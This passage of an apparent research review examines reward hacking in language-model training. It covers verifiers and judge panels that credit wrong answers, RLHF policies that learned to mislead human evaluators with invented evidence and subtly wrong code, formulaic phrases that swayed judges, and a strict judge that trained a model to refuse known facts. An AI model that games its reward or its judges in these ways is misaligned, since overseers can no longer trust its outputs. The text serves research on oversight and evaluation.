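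The exploitation rate divides by new credits, whereas a false-positive rate would divide by all unmet criteria. It can therefore rise simply because the policy runs out of genuine improvements, even if its wrong answers are no more convincing than before. This probably explains part of the rise, since the panel's scores leveled off under the weak verifier. The exploitation rate also counts only errors that all three panel models noticed. Stronger reviewers could therefore see many of the exploits, but the rate misses any that fooled even one panel model.

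The panel was not always right either. Its unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the individual panel models did, so some of its 15–21% may be errors by the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

They then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason the verifier had failed:

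- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left unstated.
- In 29%, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea but not the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models made each kind of error in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier, seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree, as one would expect if some criteria are harder to check. Matching proportions do not show that the two verifiers accept the same wrong answers, however, because they can make the same kinds of error on different answers.

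### Human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar change with human evaluators. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a model trained to predict people's ratings.

In a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In a programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether the policy had produced an output before or after training.

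| Task | Training reward | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of people's general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise did not come from reduced effort.

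In the reading task, the trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, it made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The original policy's program passed 58%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

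Wen and colleagues also trained policies with rewards based on the true answers and the full set of tests. On a sample of 160 problems per task, correctness improved and the evaluators' false-positive rate rose much less than before, so the flawed rewards caused most of the original rise.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code never gave the reward model the passage, and it gave the policy only the beginning, which was too short to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. Neither model had the information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the policy could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

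Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment that used general chat preferences, this time with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether their changes would also have made people harder to mislead.

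The programming task had milder faults, so its result is the stronger of the two, though it rests on only ten evaluators. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. In a related finding, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language, but it did not measure how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

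In the reading task, the policy could do little better than guess between the two answers, and in Zhou's main experiment even a reward for correct answers barely raised accuracy. In both, making wrong answers more convincing was the easiest way to gain reward. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy the whole passage, it learned to answer correctly instead. Wang's larger policy is a partial exception. It could improve when rewarded for correct answers, but it did not improve reliably when judges provided the reward.

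### When a reviewer becomes part of the reward

A reviewer's verdict often affects later training. A team may read a policy's outputs, add tests for the mistakes it notices, discard runs that look bad and release the version that looks best. The final policy has then been selected for the reviewer's approval as well as the original reward, so that approval has in effect become part of the reward.

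The formula at the start of this section also covers this case, with the reviewer's acceptance rate as $v$. If training keeps only the date functions that the reviewer accepted, the reviewer's false-positive rate on the remaining wrong functions rises from 12.5% to 53%. The review still removed seven out of eight wrong functions, but the team can't use the 12.5% rate to estimate how many wrong functions a second review would miss.

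The size of the effect depends on how much the reviewer's verdicts influence training. A person who reads a few outputs from each of ten finished runs and picks one run has much less influence than a judge that scores every output. Reviewers can also influence the reward indirectly. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, evaluators scored no outputs during training, but the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. They imitated this by using the two easiest tests for each problem as the reward, and training on that reward raised the evaluators' false-positive rate.

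A check remains independent only while no decision about training depends on it, as with the hidden exact-match check in Zhou's main experiment. Once a developer uses its results to repair a reward or choose between versions of a policy, later results from the same check may overstate how good the policy is. Casual inspection does not avoid the problem, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers who spot-check a few outputs are human reviewers too and may wrongly conclude that the model has improved.

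### From other judges to the reward writer

These experiments test whether other reviewers accept the exploits, but not whether the person or model that wrote the reward would. The transfer results are most relevant to a language model that writes a rubric or judging prompt and later reviews outputs only by reading them. That model would be in much the same position as the other judges in Zhou's experiment, and would probably accept many of the same wrong answers.

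A reward writer might catch these errors by reviewing outputs differently. When Zhou's judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it rejected nearly all of the wrong answers it had previously accepted. Whether the same model recognised the exploits therefore depended on the review procedure. Arithmetic makes exploits easy to catch this way, because the judge could solve most of the problems itself.

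Transfer between judges is also weak evidence about rewards written as code, because an output can exploit a missing test without looking especially convincing. The programming task of Wen and colleagues is the closest to this case, since both the reward and the review relied on simple tests. After training, some wrong programs that passed the reward's tests also passed new tests that the evaluators wrote. This is good evidence that a reviewer who tests programs the way the reward does will miss more of the exploits that training produces. The evaluators still rejected 52% of the wrong programs after training, which is compatible with the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

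## What reward records and extra judges cannot reveal

A developer who worries that the writer and the reviewer share a weakness can look for further errors in the detailed record of outputs and verdicts that training already produces, or add language models as extra judges. Both are easy to do and can expose some errors, but collecting more records or adding more judges does not expose the rest.

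### Two accounts of one training run

The training record contains the prompts, the policy's outputs, the verifier's verdicts, and anything a developer can compute from them, such as the size and direction of each update. Moya and colleagues ask what a developer can learn from this record about hacks, which are wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

Suppose training against the five date tests produces two functions that pass them all. Function A counts 29 February and function B leaves it out. At least two accounts of the task fit these verdicts:

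- The task uses the ordinary calendar, so A is correct and B is a hack.
- The task uses a calendar in which every year has 365 days, as some climate models do, so B is correct and A is a hack.

None of the tests crosses 29 February, so no verdict is evidence for one account over the other. Suppose we run the training twice, once with each account true, using the same starting policy and the same random choices. The first prompt, outputs and verdicts are the same in both runs, so the first update is too. The updated policies then produce the same next outputs, and this continues to the end of training, so the two runs leave identical records.

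Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this. The first is on detecting whether any hacks exist. On a third account, either calendar is acceptable and neither function is a hack, yet the record is still the same. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise the alarm equally often whether or not there are hacks.

Knowing that one of the functions is a hack does not help identify which one it is. The monitor labels A the same way under both original accounts, and that label is wrong under one of them. Guessing at random doesn't avoid this, because any monitor has at least a one-half chance of error under at least one of the accounts.

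Because of the same swap, a developer can't guarantee that a correction to the updates will make hacks rarer without making correct outputs rarer. If the first account is true, the correction must make B less common but not A. If the second is true, it must make A less common but not B. The correction is the same in both cases, so it must fail in at least one. For example, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy can limit how much the probability of hacks changes but can't ensure that it falls.

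The proofs assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output, and a record with no other information about correctness. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct outputs doesn't help, because even more accounts then fit its verdicts. Changing the verifier can help. For example, adding a test for 28 February to 1 March 2024 would separate A from B, but someone must first know which answer to expect.

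A monitor can still succeed on a particular task if it relies on an assumption about correctness. Flagging outputs such as "{" relies on the assumption that a solution to a mathematics problem contains some mathematics, and flagging a sudden jump in reward relies on the assumption that real skill grows gradually. Such assumptions are often sensible, but they do not come from the verdicts, and the absence of flags is reassuring only to the extent that the assumption is sound.

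### What averaging removes

Other judges supply verdicts that the training record lacks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much their average improves on a single judge. In the simplest version of their model, judge $j$ gives an output the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the output's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share, and $u_j$ is an error of judge $j$ alone. Across the policy's outputs, both kinds of error average zero and vary independently. Averaging $J$ judges leaves an error with variance

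$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

More judges shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's error and $\rho$ the correlation between two judges' errors, which here equals $\mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$. The variance of the average error is then $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

This is the effective number of judges, meaning the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally precise.

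| Judges | Effective number, $\rho = 0.2$ | Effective number, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 |

The ceiling is $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of judges is worth more than two independent ones.

In the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 candidates, the winner's reward overstated its quality by 2.3. Suppose we replace that reward with the average score from five judges, each as noisy as the reward was, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The overstatement falls to about 1.5. Nearly 1.3 of this comes from errors the judges share, so even an unlimited number of such judges would leave an overstatement of 1.3.

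Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five real judges on grade-school mathematics problems, using the judges' scores to choose among 32 answers per problem from a very small model. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average. Around 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Rating each answer by its lowest score, or giving correlated judges less weight, was not detectably better than a plain average.

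### Agreement and stronger judges

Suppose every judge gives a date function 9 out of 10. The function may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5, with every judge overrating it by 4. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an output's quality and subtracting it from the judges' shared error leaves all the scores unchanged. This resembles the swap of functions A and B, except that here we can't tell the two explanations apart even with scores from many judges.

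How much the judges disagree depends only on their separate errors $u_j$, so they can disagree widely while their average is accurate, or agree closely on an output they all overrate.

Agreement among judges rules out many of their individual mistakes. Suppose a policy produces 100 wrong outputs, and five of them exploit an error that all the judges share. Each judge always accepts those five and accepts each of the other 95 with an independent probability of 20%. On average, a single judge accepts 24 of the 100, three judges unanimously accept about 5.8, and five judges about 5.03. The first few extra judges help a lot, but after that almost every wrong output that still passes exploits the shared error. A policy trained on the unanimous verdict would get nearly all its undeserved reward from that error.

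Some developers discard outputs on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that this can remove the cases where one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others miss. The judges agree on all the remaining outputs, where a shared error is hardest to see.

Comparing a panel of judges with one stronger judge can't establish how large the panel's shared error is unless the developer already knows something about the stronger judge's own errors. If the stronger judge scores an output 2 points too low, every other judge appears to overrate that output by 2. Afrin and Shihab show that independent errors in the stronger judge's scores look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. If the stronger judge makes the same mistake as the panel, the mistake cancels out and the panel looks accurate.

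Two standards can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The covariance between the two sets of measured errors then recovers the panel's true error covariance. Afrin and Shihab consider the independence assumption most credible when the standards work differently, such as an exact checker and a language model. When they compared two judges from different model families as standards, the judges' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one judge was a poor standard for open-ended work.

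### How few judges a panel can amount to

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the effective number on pairs of answers in which the better answer was labeled.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
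| Six frontier models and five small open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier judges came from different companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. A panel mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

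Wrong labels may explain part of the correlation, because judges that answer correctly are then counted as making the same error. This matters most for accurate judges, whose real errors are few, so the false ones make up a larger share of the total. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but this is weak evidence that wrong labels matter as little for the frontier judges.

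The effective number describes the precision of an average, so it does not directly give the chance that every judge is wrong at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine judges with an effective number of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Requiring unanimous approval would not have caught those 51 mistakes.

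### Judges built in different ways

These panels consist of language models that work in much the same way, so a judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They compared TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All the judges applied the same written criteria to the same outputs, which included essays, chatbot replies and answers to questions.

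For each decision model, Rao and Callison-Burch took its 84 most confident errors, 12 from each of seven collections of outputs, and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong answer. The expected figures come from how often each language model gave that answer on other outputs with the same criterion and human rating, so they already account for a language model's general tendency to rate too low or too high.

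| Decision model | Language-model judges | Errors repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Cheaper versions | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Jev | More expensive versions | 94.8% | 52.0% |
| Decider | Cheaper versions | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Decider | More expensive versions | 79.8% | 47.8% |

Combining the judges' verdicts never significantly outperformed the most accurate single judge. Using judges that were more expensive and differently designed therefore did little to make their errors independent, at least for the errors that a confident judge would be least likely to refer for a second opinion.

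The study can't show how many of these shared errors are real. Human raters disagreed about 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Either problem would make the judges appear wrong on the same items.

A policy probably also couldn't exploit many of the errors, because they made ratings too low. In six of the seven collections, Jev and all three cheaper language models gave lower ratings on average than people did.

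Judges that are all too strict can still distort training when their votes are combined. Yue and Vance, whose strict judge taught a model to refuse questions about the capitals of former states, repeated the experiment with a majority vote of five judges. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers on this subject, and the trained models then refused to name 85% to 95% of the capitals they had known. The usual measurements did not expose such losses. Models trained by single judges refused about as many known answers overall as models trained with random rejections at the same rate, but their refusals were concentrated on particular subjects.

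### Training against several judges

Researchers tested panels as a defence against reward hacking before language-model judges became common. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

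When the reward was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 outputs, the two cautious methods prevented the decline in quality that a single reward model eventually caused. The plain average did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a penalty 20 times as large, which also held back improvement.

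Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one member doesn't overrate the output, so it can't protect against an error that all of them share. The experiment could also have missed some shared errors. The large reward model that defined true quality also labeled the small models' training data, so any preference they learned from it counted as correct.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and varied the reward models from an earlier stage of training. In some groups of five, the models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. In others, the seeds differed from the start of pretraining, when a model first learns from general text. The groups with different pretraining seeds gave better results, and both kinds of group usually beat a single reward model.

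Five kinds of exploit survived even in the more varied ensembles. In one task, the policy learned to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the human preference data were lists. In another, summaries doubled in length. All the members had learned to associate these features with good answers, and they extrapolated in the same way once the policy produced far more of them than the training data contained. A policy can therefore exploit an ensemble even when its members disagree about ordinary outputs.

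Using judges from different model families doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, using as the reward the average verdict of four evaluators from different families, one of which was the model itself. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept increasing. The model had learned to use formulaic phrases that drew favorable verdicts from most of the evaluators. When the model was its own sole evaluator, such phrases included "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

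The four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Zhou's judges, drawn from three families, also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Zhou argues that diversifying judges doesn't restore reliable supervision when none of them works out an answer independently and checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one.

### Knowledge from outside the verdicts

A real reviewer knows more than the training record contains. Anyone who reads "count the days between two dates" will assume the ordinary calendar unless told otherwise, which rules out the account in which function B is correct. Moya and colleagues allow for this, since their limits apply only while the competing accounts remain possible. Even a little outside information can matter. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly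 instead of collapsing.

Review may therefore succeed despite these limits, but only if the reviewer uses knowledge that the verdicts don't supply. The reward's writer has that knowledge when the error is unforeseen, as when someone who knows the leap-year rule forgets to handle leap days.

The writer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year also brings in an outside belief, but it is wrong about 1900. If two functions pass all the tests and only one handles 1900 correctly, this writer will prefer the one that gets it wrong. A panel of judges with the same mistaken belief would confirm the choice unanimously. A calendar for 1900 would settle the question, but none of the judges would see a reason to check one.

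## The gap between producing, recognising and specifying good outputs

Checking something is usually easier than making it. This generator–verifier gap is one reason to expect review to work, but researchers use the term for several different things, none of which is quite the ability a reward writer needs.

### Three meanings of the gap

In computer science, the gap between producing and recognising a solution is a difference in the amount of computation each requires. A program can check a finished Sudoku by going once through the rows, columns and boxes. No known method solves every large Sudoku in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would follow from P ≠ NP. If they are right, checking a solution to some problems inherently takes less computation than finding one.

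Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether a model can improve its own output by checking it. The model writes many answers, scores each one, and keeps those it scores well. The gap is the average quality of the kept answers minus the average quality of all of them:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the generator, $g$ the verifier, $J$ the average quality, and $f[w_g]$ the generator's distribution after reweighting by the verifier's scores. When a model checks itself, $f$ and $g$ are the same. Suppose answers to one prompt are either right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects each. If $p$ is the share of right answers, $t$ the true-positive rate, $e$ the false-positive rate and $a$ the share of all answers accepted, the gap becomes

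$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(t-e)}{a}$$

The sign of the gap depends only on $t-e$, the verifier's discrimination. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. If it accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, 73% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 33 percentage points. A model that is 99% accurate could gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest gain possible. For the 40% model, the relative gap is 33/60, or 55%.

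The term can also refer to a difference in skill between two models, one acting as the policy and the other as the judge. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the policy's.

A model can be bad at checking answers that are easy to check in theory. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters) from 9% to 26%. The three smaller models gained almost nothing, although the computation needed to check a grid was the same for all of them.

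### Specifying a rule in advance

A reviewer judging one output needs only one correct verdict, but a reward writer needs a rule that gives the correct verdict on every output the policy might produce, including outputs that appear only after training has changed the policy. If there are 200 kinds of output and the writer handles each correctly with an independent probability of 99%, the rule has only a 13% chance of containing no errors.

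The same person can be better at producing good outputs than at recognising them, and better at recognising them than at specifying them. Suppose a programmer knows about ordinary leap years but not about the exception for 1900. They write the day-counting function by calling a standard date library, which applies the full calendar rules, so their function is right for every date. If they reviewed someone else's function, they would notice a wrong answer for February 2024 but accept one for February 1900. Their five tests, which serve as the specification, catch neither mistake.

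For this programmer, the 2024 mistake is an unforeseen error and the 1900 mistake is a blind spot, even though they can produce a function that avoids both.

A judge looks at outputs one at a time, but if its instructions are fixed, it is in effect a rule for judging every possible output, so it needs to do more than recognise good outputs among typical ones.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compared recognising with specifying on 164 short programming problems. A thorough set of tests had already sorted 2,464 programs into correct and wrong. Each model judged these programs one at a time. It also wrote its own tests from the problem description, and the researchers ran those tests on the same programs. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method accepts most correct programs and few wrong ones.

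| Qwen2.5 model | F1, judging | F1, own tests | Correct programs passed by own tests | Wrong programs passed | Wrong programs passed, filtered tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.76 | 0.48 | 33% | 6% | 17% |
| 7B | 0.85 | 0.31 | 19% | 2% | 9% |
| 14B | 0.74 | 0.44 | 29% | 3% | 8% |
| 72B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 42% | 3% | 8% |

Every model recognised correct programs much better than its tests did. Most of the tests' errors, however, were harmless for this argument, because the tests failed correct programs far more often than they passed incorrect ones.

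The last column is closer to how developers use such tests. They usually keep tests only if a reference solution passes, as in the procedure for DeepSeek-V3.2. When Chen and colleagues applied this filter, between 20% and 39% of the test suites remained. These rejected at most about 5% of correct programs but accepted 8% to 17% of wrong ones. The remaining suites may cover easier problems, so the before-and-after comparison is rough. Still, the filter removes the errors that block correct programs and leaves those that a policy can exploit.

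The models chose useful inputs but often gave the wrong expected result. In a separate set of tests written by the 14B model, Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected value with the value a correct program returned, and the share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs.

Specifying good outputs is easy when a short rule covers the whole task. In another test, models had to pick out the words in a list of 15 that met a condition, such as containing a double letter. They scored 0.60 to 0.77 when judging each word individually, 0.26 to 0.48 when listing all the matches, and about 0.99 when writing the condition as code. A short description of a programming problem rarely covers every case.

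These models answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning, the difference between judging words and listing them disappeared for GPT-5.1. For writing tests, the gap between judging and specifying fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for a Claude Opus model and did not shrink for GPT-5.1.

Gaps in a specification are also hard to notice when reading it. Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing lists of acceptable answers noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. A missing leap-year test may be hard to notice for the same reason, but the study did not cover missing tests.

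### How a simple verifier helps training

The gap between producing and recognising good outputs may explain part of why reinforcement learning works. Suppose a developer has pairs of outputs and knows which output people prefer in each pair. They can train the policy directly on the pairs, or they can train a reward model on the pairs and use its scores of new outputs to train the policy. Using a reward model adds no information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy under idealised assumptions, including that reward models and policies can represent equally complex patterns.

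In summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning produced summaries that were preferred 10 to 12 percentage points more often than those from direct training on preferences, across different amounts of training data. They suggest that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies.

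Two tests of this removed the difference in difficulty. For two-word summaries, which are almost as easy to write as to judge, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the reward counted how many words matched a human-written summary in the same order. A verifier for this reward has to know the human summary, and a policy that knows it can copy it.

As further support, Swamy and colleagues cite the finding that reward scores computed from a policy's own output probabilities were less accurate than scores from a separate reward model. They attribute this to the policy having to learn the harder skill of writing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that such a model can learn to judge without learning to write, because its scores depend on how much training changed an output's probability. If the probability of a correct answer doubles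 from one in a billion to two in a billion while the probabilities of wrong answers stay the same, the model scores the correct answer higher but will still almost never produce it. The paper also describes a small model that learned to check round trips through a network but produced no correct ones. The lower accuracy must therefore have another cause, though the simplicity of judging could still explain why it helps to train a separate reward model first.

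### What a simple verifier leaves out

A simple reward is easy to learn because it ignores most of the differences between outputs. Suppose it depends on only a few features $\varphi(y)$ of an output:

$$R(y) = r(\varphi(y))$$

Any two outputs with the same features then get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. The five date tests reduce each function to the five numbers it returns, so the correct function and the one that ignores leap days both belong to the smaller set of policies that do well by the simple rule. Searching that set saves effort, but the reward doesn't favour the correct function within it.

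A simple rule leaves errors when it is incomplete. A Sudoku checker is simple but covers the whole task, because any grid that passes is a solution. Nobody has a complete rule for a good summary, and a learned one may rely on something like length, as in the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that in creative work the verifier judges quality only approximately, so selecting with it raises expected quality but cannot guarantee a correct output.

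### Models that check their own answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine problem sets, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This is essentially Song and colleagues' gap for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer.

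Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking other models in the same family, and most from checking models in other families. A verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to those of the model it was checking. Models better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers.

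Part of the reason is that some models already check their work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such a model has probably removed the mistakes it can find before it gives its answer, so a second check adds little. A small gain from self-checking therefore doesn't mean the model is bad at noticing errors in general.

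Differences in skill also affect the comparison between families. A strong model checking itself is tested only on a strong model's mistakes, while the average over other families includes mistakes by weak models. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers and compared errors on problems that every generator sometimes got wrong. The Qwen2.5-72B verifier accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models may share some mistakes, but nearly every verifier did worse against stronger generators.

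Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Strong models were more likely to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. As a policy improves during training, its remaining errors may therefore become harder for a fixed judge to notice, even if that judge plays no part in training.

On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers but did not get consistently better or worse at rejecting wrong ones. Verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

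*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had experts label every step of 200 olympiad proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then had each model check its own steps. On nearly every problem, the model agreed with the experts about a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is limited evidence that models recognise correct steps better than they produce them, because a verifier that called every step correct would agree with the experts exactly as often as the steps were correct. Many weaker verifiers did call almost every step correct.

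The best verifier, GPT-5, did much better, with an accuracy of 87% averaged over correct and incorrect steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, but Gemini's errors were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch. So Pandit and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of Gemini's difficulty came from checking its own work.

### Facts, and cases where recognition falls behind

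Checking an answer about a fact usually requires knowing the fact. Song and colleagues found that filtering a model's own answers to a set of trivia questions improved accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues likewise measured smaller gains on factual questions than on mathematics and logic.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a large gap between producing and recognising correct answers. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 answered correctly half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of false ones. The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, whereas Song and colleagues had models check their own mistakes, which a model is probably more likely to accept. A judge built from the same model as the policy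 is closer to the setup Song and colleagues used.

Davidson and colleagues also taught smaller models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it, and recognition survived later training on other material better than production did. When further training replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. A model like this, used as a judge, would give full reward to outdated answers. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this error with weekly music charts, often accepting a song that had held a given rank one week earlier or later.

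Models can also be better at producing good outputs than at recognising them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported early evidence that models can produce impressive text and images without a matching ability to understand them. In experiments by Song and colleagues, small models solved some mathematics problems but gained nothing from filtering their answers. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model answered 513 very hard exam questions and another questioned its answers. A pair of Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, accepted 32% of wrong initial answers and only 25% of right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the pair's acceptance of an answer was clearly no sign that it was correct. A GPT and Gemini pair accepted 37% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones.

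### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics is the clearest case in which checking keeps up with production. Lean is a program that checks a proof line by line against fixed logical rules, provided someone has written the proof in its formal language. Reddy and Karmakar list three properties of a good verifier: its verdicts track the truth, running it takes much less effort than producing an answer, and a generator can't systematically earn reward from it by making false claims. They argue that verifiers with all three exist today only for formally defined tasks, such as checking proofs, running programs and applying the rules of a game.

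*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that searches through large numbers of partial proofs. The proof checker Lean accepted each of its final proofs, with no steps missing. Lean's check does not depend on whether a mathematician could have found the proof or has time to read it, so it is equally reliable however much the system and its human reviewers differ in skill.

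Language models can also check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *QED* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.5 examined 214 attempted proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17, all of which experts upheld. With so few acceptances, the verifier's true error rate on proofs it accepts could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence). The result also doesn't show how reliable this verifier would be as a training reward, and a policy would have far more to exploit in it than in Lean's logical rules.

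Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For AlphaProof Nexus, experts reviewed the statements as well as the proofs. Suppose a developer asks for a day-counting function and a proof that it meets a formal specification that defines a leap year as any year divisible by four. Lean will accept a valid proof that the function meets this specification, even though the function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

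Reading a statement and its definitions takes much less work than reading a long proof, but small slips in them are easy to miss. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A slip can also make a theorem far too easy to prove. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a policy rewarded for accepted proofs could find the contradiction long before it found a proof of the intended theorem.

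## When a policy outgrows the writer's ability to judge

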